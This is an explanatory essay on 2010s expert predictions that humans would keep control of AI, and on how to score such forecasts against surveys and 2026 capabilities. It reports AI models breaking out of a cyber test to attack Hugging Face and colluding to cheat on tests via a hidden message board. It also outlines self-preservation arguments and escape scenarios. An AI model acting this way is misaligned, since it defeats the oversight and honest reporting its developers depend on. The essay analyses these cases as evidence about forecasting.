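# Expert predictions from 2010 to 2020 that humans would stay in control of AI, and how they turned out

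## What was being promised when experts said humans would stay in control?

In January 2015 Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory, addressed the fear that people would one day lose control of some artificial intelligences. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," he said, as the BBC reported in *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*.

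Throughout the 2010s, researchers, scientific panels and government officials said that humans would stay in control of artificial intelligence (AI). The AI of those years could recognise speech, label photographs and win board games, but the reassurances were about far more capable machines that nobody had built. Other well-known people warned of the opposite. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that such machines could "spell the end of the human race". By 2026 AI companies had begun to report models that broke out of their tests, which is some evidence that both camps have to account for. Comparing the predictions first requires establishing what the speakers meant, because they used "AI" for several kinds of machine and "control" for several kinds of success.

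### Which machine, and when

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Survey researchers have mostly used a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey, defined HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that matched a person's mind but cost a thousand times a person's wage would be general AI but not HLMI. Superintelligence, a higher standard still, is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

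A forecast for one of these milestones can't stand in for a forecast of another, and even small changes in wording shift the answers considerably. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of "full automation of labor", when machines could take over every occupation, within 122 years. That was much later than their 50% date for HLMI, although machines that beat workers at every task would seem able to take over most occupations. The gap narrowed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for full automation came forward by 48 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses the same initials for a lower bar, machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

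Superintelligence adds a further difficulty, since some people who expect general AI doubt that it will lead to superintelligence. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, estimated in a 2021 podcast interview that general AI was 20 to 25 years away (Future of Life Institute, *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence*). He also expected machines to far outperform people in mathematics, but was not convinced that any machine would surpass them in every respect.

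### What it means to lose control

The mildest failure is a control incident, in which an AI system acts outside the bounds its developer set and the developer then regains control. The AI company OpenAI disclosed one in July 2026. While it was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, broke out of it and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

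An oversight gap exists when a developer could not reliably detect or stop a system acting outside its bounds, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. In spring 2026, a group of OpenAI models began colluding to cheat on cybersecurity tests and swapped notes on a secret message board. OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks, as The Washington Post reported in *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026).

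Lasting loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system and cannot regain the ability. No real example exists, but a system could, for instance, copy itself onto computers in many countries faster than anyone could find the copies and switch them off. Control could also be lost gradually, if companies and governments under competitive pressure handed over more and more decisions until the decisions were too complex for anyone to take back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, holds that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control in this full sense, though evidence for the component skills is growing. It takes that judgement from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February, before the summer's disclosures.

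Forecasts can therefore fail at one level and hold at another. The message board would count against a 2015 forecast that engineers would always spot misbehaviour promptly, but not against a forecast that humanity would never permanently lose control of its machines.

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how hard it must be to regain control. The Safety Report's 2026 definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, covers only cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes that wording alongside the Safety Report's earlier definition. A bill from the US senators Josh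 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The attack on Hugging Face is a loss of control under the senators' definition but not under the Safety Report's. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes one policy practitioner who said the term was still "poorly defined to date".

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks events by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to interrupt. The mildest grade is "deviation", followed by "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, and "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction. The scheme works well for accidents, but it has no obvious place for a gap in oversight that has not yet caused one, and many of the decade's reassurances were claims about oversight.

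### Why people expected to stay in control

The most common reassurance was the distance argument, that control is safe for now because general AI is decades or centuries away. For this to hold, the date must be correct. It must also be true, though this usually went unstated, that nobody can lose control of anything less than general AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting and getting goals, and concludes that people can lose degrees of it to AI far below superintelligence, and have long been able to. Such a broad definition makes that conclusion fairly easy to reach, but the Hugging Face attack fits a much narrower definition and did not take a superintelligence. Even a correct date gives no reason to expect control once general AI arrives.

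The motive argument is that AI will not resist people because it has no will or survival instinct. Evolution gave animals a fear of death, and nothing comparable shaped computer programs. The main reply is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would share subgoals such as staying switched on. A program that keeps a warehouse stocked cannot do its job after someone turns it off, so it has a reason to avoid being turned off even if it feels no fear. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) says that any sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, since these help with almost any objective.

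Pointing out that machines lack instincts does not answer that reply. The motive argument holds only if AI systems will not pursue goals persistently enough for the logic to apply, or if training can remove the tendency. This is partly an empirical question. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

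People who accepted that powerful machines might misbehave could still make the safeguards argument, that developers will notice danger in time and build in adequate protections. Horvitz expressed this kind of confidence in 2015. The argument requires that somebody see the warning sign and understand it, that a working remedy exist, and that the developer be willing to pay for it while competitors press on. Every developer of a dangerous system has to meet these conditions, including the careless ones. In the 2021 interview, Selman worried about commercial pressure, saying that systems might become so useful and valuable that aligning them with human values gets less attention.

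The same event can affect these arguments differently. Weeks of unnoticed cheating by AI models are direct evidence against the safeguards argument. They are evidence against the motive argument only if the models had some aim of their own beyond a high test score, and they don't affect the dates in the distance argument.

Hardly anyone said how long humans would stay in control. Speakers gave a date for general AI, or said it was far off, and left their listeners to infer that people would stay in charge at least until then. The surveys were also about when general AI would arrive. The 2019 questionnaire included the question "How likely is it that HLMI exists in 10 years?" A respondent who answered "very unlikely" had made no forecast about who would be in control in 2029, since control could fail before general AI arrived. Nor did predicting an early arrival mean predicting a loss of control,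 since general AI could arrive early and stay under control.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Most of these habits were already visible in the field's first collective statement on the subject. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers, Horvitz commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. He and Selman co-chaired it. Its charge, which AAAI still publishes, included responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The 25 members were leading figures in the field, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Peter Stone, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, many of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had debated the safety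 of recombinant DNA in 1975.

In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman issued an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about a "coming singularity", the upheaval that futurists expected to follow. It was also sceptical about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup on control advised the field to tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to explain the reasons for "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

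The interim report gives no dates or probabilities, and it never sets out the rationale for comfort that scientists were meant to share. The closest it comes to a reason is a comparison with 1975, when biologists faced a sudden new power to modify genes. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace that AI scientists openly called somewhat disappointing. This is a version of the distance argument, based on the field's recent pace. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) gave the public the same message in July, reporting that the scientists agreed "we are a long way from Hal", the computer that takes over the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

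Though not alarmed, the panel still wanted research into better methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. For the shorter term, the panel recommended systems that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, smoother handovers between automated reasoning and human control, and early defensive work against malicious software that could learn. Much of this would look familiar on a safety research agenda today, so if the panel made a mistake, it was more about how urgent the work was than about which topics to study.

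The collective wording also hid some disagreement. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on control and was in charge of the interim report's most reassuring passage. *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post by a computer scientist who spoke with him, reports that he nevertheless thought machines could outthink people within the next couple of decades and definitely would eventually. He expected two milestones, easy conversation with computers and then a "chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improves itself.

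*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) is the founding memo for a century-long programme of reports at Stanford University. In it, Horvitz traced the idea for the programme to the panel and listed loss of control among the programme's topics. He wrote that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted", and that studies might calm them by showing the feared outcomes to be infeasible or might guide efforts to make those outcomes less likely.

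On 4 January 2015 Selman spoke at the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), a meeting of AI builders with economists, lawyers and philosophers. *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman's slides for the talk, describes the general sentiment of 2009 as careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action"; warnings had come from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically, mainly because machine perception had started to work after more than fifty years. Much of the improvement came from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Selman noted that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. Selman saw no consensus on what to do next and thought the more promising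 course was to agree on safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules to watch over it. The distance argument had lost ground, and the safeguards argument was replacing it. That August *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* (Ju, 2015), a Cornell news article, described a new grant for Selman and a colleague, Carla Gomes, to predict whether superintelligence was possible and, if so, when it might come.

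Selman later described the panel's view in a way that is easier to defend than what the panel wrote. In 2021 he remembered a consensus that it was "almost too early to worry" and thought this had been right at the time, since AI was still an academic pursuit. That is a claim about timing, but the interim report had made a claim about likelihood. A low likelihood ought not to change much in five years just because computer vision and speech recognition begin to work. If it did change, the panel's confidence had depended on the state of the technology in 2009 more than its wording suggested.

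### Which statements count

The panel met just before the decade began, so it serves as a baseline, although *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) reprinted the same text in a book on the singularity. For the decade itself, this report includes a statement if a named person or body with standing in AI research or policy made it in public between 2010 and 2020, and if its wording can be traced to the original or to a source from the time. The wording must be traceable because retellings can embellish a statement from the first day. For example, the BBC ran a headline that Horvitz believed AI "will not kill us", but the words in the article were about losing control.

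A rule like this favours people who liked to speak in public, and it could miss much of what researchers told one another. The organisers of the Puerto Rico meeting, for example, admitted no press and shared no one's remarks without permission. The programme, which the Future of Life Institute published that October, links to slides from Selman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but not from Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, or Elon Musk, both of whom also spoke. Committee documents are public, but they smooth over dissent like McAllester's. Surveys reach quieter researchers, though only 352 of the 1,634 people contacted in 2016 replied. Striking sentences are also more likely to survive than hedged ones, so the public record probably makes the experts of the 2010s look more certain than they were.

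## How can old predictions be scored, and against what?

A prediction is easy to score when the forecaster gave a probability and defined the event exactly. Few of the people who expected humans to stay in control did either. A scorer can still use the standard methods to identify what is missing from a remark like Horvitz's in 2015 and how much of it they can fairly fill in.

### Forecasts that carry a number

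The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Let f be the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and let N be the number of forecasts. Then

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A lower score is better. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 every time. Because the errors are squared, overconfidence can worsen a score much more than it can improve it. Cutting the forecast from 10% to 1% improves the score by about 0.01 if the event does not happen and worsens it by 0.17 if it does.

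The score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A person who thinks the chance is p but announces f should expect a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. Nobody kept such scores for people who gave interviews about AI in the 2010s, so they faced no penalty for sounding surer than they were.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will often be surprised. If someone gives each of ten events a 10% chance and one happens, their average score is 0.09, which is better than the 0.10 they would have got by ruling out all ten. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly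 calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

Testing calibration takes many forecasts of separate events, and most people who spoke in public about control made one or two. The 2016 survey doesn't solve this problem, because its 352 respondents were forecasting the same few events. If general AI arrives early, nearly everyone who expected it late will be wrong together, which would be much weaker evidence of poor calibration than 352 independent mistakes.

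Any score also needs a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether a prediction came true. Ideally the forecaster sets it in advance. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, give two contrasting examples. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. His prediction needs little interpretation. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, but readers have to study his paper carefully to work out what would count as one.

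People can disagree about whether a prediction came true even when a numerical test is used to judge it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts AI models into unfamiliar, game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Two people who had bet on opposite sides of whether the model would reach 90% could both claim to have won, unless they had agreed on the software.

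### Statements that carry no number

Most of the decade's reassurances were flat statements or used words such as "unlikely". If a scorer translated those words into probabilities, the result would depend on the translation. For example, the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes in the AAAI panel's 2009 report could reasonably mean 1% or 30%. If such an outcome came about, the panel's Brier score would be 0.98 on the first reading and 0.49 on the second. Brier scores therefore make sense only for people who gave probabilities themselves.

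A scorer can still check whether everyone else's claims have come true. Armstrong and Sotala recommend reducing each statement to its most reasonable testable version, without exaggerating claims the scorer dislikes or weakening ones the scorer favours. Four grades are then enough to score the claims.

- Wrong: events have already contradicted the claim.
- Right so far: events have tested the claim and it has held.
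- Not yet due: the test still lies ahead.
- Too vague to score: no event would settle the matter, usually because the speaker gave no date or never said what "control" meant.

A prediction that has been right so far is easy to confuse with one that isn't due yet, and the difference is when it can fail. "No general AI before 2060" could fail on any day until then, so each year that passes is a small test. "General AI by 2045" could come true early but can't fail until 2045. Many warnings are like the 2045 claim because the people making them predict that something will happen eventually, while most reassurers predict that it won't. A scorer who overlooks this will make the reassurers look better than they were, because their claims have had more chances to pass.

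These grades suit only predictions that something will or will not happen. A person who gave an event a 10% chance was not wrong just because it happened, and the Brier score measures how far that forecast was from the outcome.

A prediction's conclusion should also be graded separately from the reasons for it. The AAAI panel doubted that a large-scale loss of control would occur, and none has, so its conclusion is right so far. The closest its report came to giving a reason was the field's modest pace, which was wrong if read as a forecast, as Selman's 2015 talk already suggested. If someone reaches a correct conclusion for a bad reason, that is weak grounds for trusting their next one. Someone might also understand exactly why AI systems misbehave and still be wrong about when they will.

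### What quiet years are worth

Many of the reassuring predictions are right so far, because humans have not permanently lost control of any AI system. How much credit the forecasters deserve depends on how likely a decade without such a loss was anyway.

Suppose an optimist puts the chance of getting through any given year without a catastrophe at 99%, and a pessimist puts it at 95%. These views are very different, since the pessimist expects a catastrophe about once in twenty years. Yet the optimist would have given ten years without a catastrophe a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the pessimist would have given them 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The ratio of these probabilities is the strength of the evidence, about 1.5 to 1 in the optimist's favour. Someone who began undecided between the two should end up about 60% confident in the optimist.

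About 56 years without a catastrophe would shift the odds against the pessimist by a factor of 10. A single catastrophe would shift them towards the pessimist by a factor of 5, enough to offset 39 years without one.

The calculation also favors the optimist by treating every year as a fair test. The AI of 2012 could not have taken control of anything, so even a pessimist could have agreed that 2012 was safe. If only three of the ten years involved systems capable of causing trouble, the odds shift by just 1.13 to 1. Published tallies are also subject to a selection effect. People who had permanently lost control of AI might be unable to publish a tally, so any published tally will probably show no such loss.

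Smaller failures are much more informative than the absence of a catastrophe because they happen often enough to count. Optimists and pessimists should disagree about how often a model will break out of a test, so the control incidents of 2026 are relevant evidence in their dispute.

### What a database of old predictions can show

Armstrong and Sotala made an early attempt to judge AI forecasts in bulk. They used a collection of 257 predictions, dating back to 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, had gathered them from the literature. Of these, 95 predicted when a machine would have roughly human mental abilities.

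Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year so that they could be compared. If the predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he used that year. If they dated only superintelligence, or only something a little below human level, he used that date unchanged. He classified 62 of the predictions as made by experts in AI, software and related fields, and 33 as made by non-experts such as journalists and amateurs.

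The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years or more. The most common prediction, made by 21 of the 62 experts (34%), was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Among non-experts, 13 of 33 (39%) predicted the same range, and the two groups' graphs of time-to-AI looked almost the same. A graph of the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AI arriving also looked almost the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not visibly improve these forecasts. They also found little support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

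Armstrong and Sotala's explanation draws on psychological research into when experts have good judgement. Experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and badly at unique tasks where feedback comes late or never. Nobody had seen general AI arrive, so nobody had been able to learn from misjudging its arrival. Armstrong and Sotala added that people can forecast progress fairly well when it depends on hard work, but not when it depends on new ideas. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when such a problem will be solved, although Armstrong and Sotala thought the conjecture's age suggested that a solution wasn't imminent.

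Both the data and the method have drawn objections. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), a web page by a research group that studies AI forecasting, says the similarity between expert and non-expert predictions is "in doubt" because of errors in the analysis. Even if the similarity is real, non-experts may have borrowed their dates from experts. Wide disagreement proves that many individuals were wrong, but their average prediction could still be informative.

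AI Impacts also notes that the predictors meant different things by "AI". In one series of interviews, the researcher Pei Wang meant a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person. Nils Nilsson, asked the same question, meant machines that could do around 80% of human jobs. Armstrong's procedure would plot both answers on the same graph.

Such a database is also unrepresentative. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and predictions of early success are more likely to be published. AI Impacts guesses that the makeup of the group can shift the median date by around two decades, and that using volunteered statements instead of surveys shifts it by less than one decade. The database probably leaves out researchers who thought general AI was too far off to be worth putting a date on, and many of the people who offered reassurance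 held that view.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because there are only 15 of them and a prediction needed a fairly short horizon to fail by 2012. For example, a 1970 prediction of AI in 2070 could not have been on that graph.

A cluster of predictions at 16 to 25 years also does not show that the latest ones were mistaken. Someone who gave that answer in 2010 was predicting a year between 2026 and 2035, which could still prove right even though the answer may have been given out of habit. The case for wide error bars survives the objections, but the error bars have to extend in both directions. If experts could not tell when general AI would arrive, no one could rely on "decades away" as a safety margin.

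### What AI could do by December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after running several independent checking programs (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

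Mathematicians could be certain by then that the theorem was true, but they did not yet understand why. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is writing an explanation for human readers. The second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen steps without a full proof in ordinary mathematical language.

OpenAI had settled another famous problem in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem together and reached the answer about 88 hours after the first copy started. OpenAI's staff gave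 some direction by choosing which problems to pursue, moving agents onto this one when it looked promising, and having the most useful ideas from each group shared with the others.

djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that sixteen months before the Riemann proof, the big news in AI mathematics was gold medals at an olympiad for high-school students.

We can learn little from famous successes about how often a model fails, so cases where the number of attempts is public are better evidence. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems the model tried. It puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn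 three of the proofs and repaired 14.

Benchmark results are mixed even within mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set a harder test of 68 problems that no one had solved as of August 2026, which Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other AI systems solved none. Human mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, so the 3% score is hardly evidence that the model is worse than people.

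Software is the other strong area. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ranks GPT-6 Astra ahead of all rivals in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tried GPT-6 Astra on practical work before its release and judged it a fully capable AI engineer. It also reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered the model the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had wanted. If that is accurate, AI was doing a real part of AI research by late 2026, though, like an intern, it worked on problems that somebody else had chosen.

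### What was still missing

The models did less well at ordinary office work. Epoch AI tried to hand over its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it sets for people. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65% on average. In a follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee.

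Hong and colleagues give some reasons why benchmarks make AI look more capable than this. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare models with older models rather than with people, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Real work also requires someone to gather the context and deal with complications. Mathematical proofs are especially easy to grade because a computer can check them line by line, which no program can do for a research plan. Epoch's tasks come from a single research organisation, so its 65% is only a rough guide to office work in general.

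None of these tests covers physical work, and household robotics is the clearest omission. To replace a cleaner, a machine would have to navigate an unfamiliar home, handle fragile objects, and cost less than the cleaner. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be no evidence that it could do any of this. Without physical work, the tests cannot establish HLMI. The omission matters less for general AI, although people disagree about how much of a cleaner's skill is cognitive.

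### Whether this counts as general AI

Well-informed people have disagreed about whether AGI has arrived. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it had. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick was more cautious about Claude Fable 5.2 two months later, settling on "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

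Much of the disagreement is about how to treat uneven ability. One person can point out that no human could match the AI's mathematics, and another could reply that an employee who did only two-thirds of the job would soon be fired. People also disagree about what counts as the system. The Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents and some steering from OpenAI's staff, which is hard to reconcile with the word "unaided" in the definition of HLMI.

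More tests can't settle a disagreement about what "general AI" means, so it is better to score predictions under two definitions. The strict one is the usual definition taken literally, with no exceptions for open-ended work. Epoch's results show that no system had met it by December 2026. The best models of 2026 did meet the loose one, which requires a single system that can attempt most kinds of cognitive task and equals or beats skilled people at many of them, even if it does badly at others.

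The choice changes the grade of many statements. The examples below are invented, and each supposes that somebody made the statement in 2015.

| Statement | Loose definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| General AI will exist by 2020 | Wrong | Wrong |
| General AI will exist by 2040 | Right so far (it came early) | Not yet due |
| There will be no general AI before 2050 | Wrong | Right so far |
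| General AI is far off | Too vague to score | Too vague to score |

A speaker's own definition of the milestone takes priority over both of these. If the speaker didn't give one and the two grades differ, the record should include both. But the loose definition is usually the fairer test of the distance argument, because a model can be poor at planning research projects and still be very good at breaking into computers.

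## What did surveys of AI researchers predict, and how have they fared?

Unlike most people who offered reassurance about AI in the 2010s, surveyed researchers had to give at least a rough date. Most also gave probabilities, so their answers are easier to score.

### Who answered, and what they expected

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. The response rate was 65% for the general AI conferences but only 10% for the Greek association.

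Müller and Bostrom used "HLMI" for a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents by what year they thought HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075 overall, and 2024, 2050 and 2070 among the most-cited authors. The overall median of 2040 is partly due to the general AI conferences, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies and attracted people who thought the field should be pursuing general AI. The medians exclude respondents who answered "never", as 4% did for the 50% date and 17% for the 90% date.

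Even so, opinion had changed since 2006, when the organisers of a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary polled the audience. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never".

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had AAAI send an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its fellows. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and then read "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

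The survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* followed a few weeks later and went to everyone who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. It defined HLMI much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America.

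*Forecasting AI Progress* reports the 2019 survey, which went to researchers who had papers at the 2018 meetings of the same conferences. Some respondents estimated the probability of HLMI in 10, 20 and 50 years. Others were given three probabilities and estimated the year when HLMI would reach each one. After exclusions, the combined forecast from 289 answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060.

| Survey | Who received it | Replies | Milestone | Forecast |
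|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Conference-goers, Greek AI researchers, most-cited authors | 170 of 549 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 10%: 2022; 50%: 2040; 90%: 2075 |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | AAAI fellows | 80 of 193 (41%) | Superintelligence | Date ranges only; nobody chose the next 10 years |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2016 | Machine-learning authors | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 10%: 2025; 50%: 2061 |
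| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | Machine-learning authors | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 50%: 2060 |

No machine had met any of these definitions by December 2026, if only because each includes physical work or, in Etzioni's case, practically every field. The 10% dates of 2022 and 2025 passed without HLMI, as should usually happen with a 10% forecast. None of the 50% dates has arrived.

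The 10% dates got much less attention than the 50% dates, but they matter more for the argument that such AI was far off. In 2016, machine-learning researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at everything within nine years. A government that took that forecast seriously could not have put off planning until the 2050s.

Respondents to these surveys were experts in building AI, but many had spent little time on the question. In the 2016 survey, a third had thought about the arrival of high-level machine intelligence only "a little" or "very little". The field also disagreed about how general AI would come about. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most, 48% of respondents picked cognitive science, ahead of neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%).

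### The dispute over Etzioni's poll

Etzioni published his results in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, under a headline saying that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He was criticizing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which had drawn on the 2012–13 poll. Of the fellows, 92.5% had answered "more than 25 years" or "never". Etzioni regarded 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he concluded that few experts were worried.

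Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their main objection was that Etzioni had inferred from the dates experts gave that they weren't worried, without asking them about a threat. Etzioni's reasoning would imply that neither Russell nor Bostrom believed in the danger they were writing about. Russell, who was among the best-known people warning about the risk, was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought that the experts in his own poll had given too little weight to late dates.

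Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni's figures fitted Bostrom's quite well, and that an editor could have reported them with the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They compared ignoring a danger because it is 25 years away to ignoring climate change. They also compared it to the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

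In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni conceded little on the main point but apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which his article had supplied, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

The poll's ten-year window closed in March 2026 without superintelligence arriving. Even the models released that autumn fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own staff, so none was much smarter than the best people in practically every field. All 80 fellows were right about those ten years, but so was Russell, so the result doesn't settle their dispute. If superintelligence arrives by 2041, the 7.5% who chose 10 to 25 years will be right and those who chose "more than 25 years" will be wrong.

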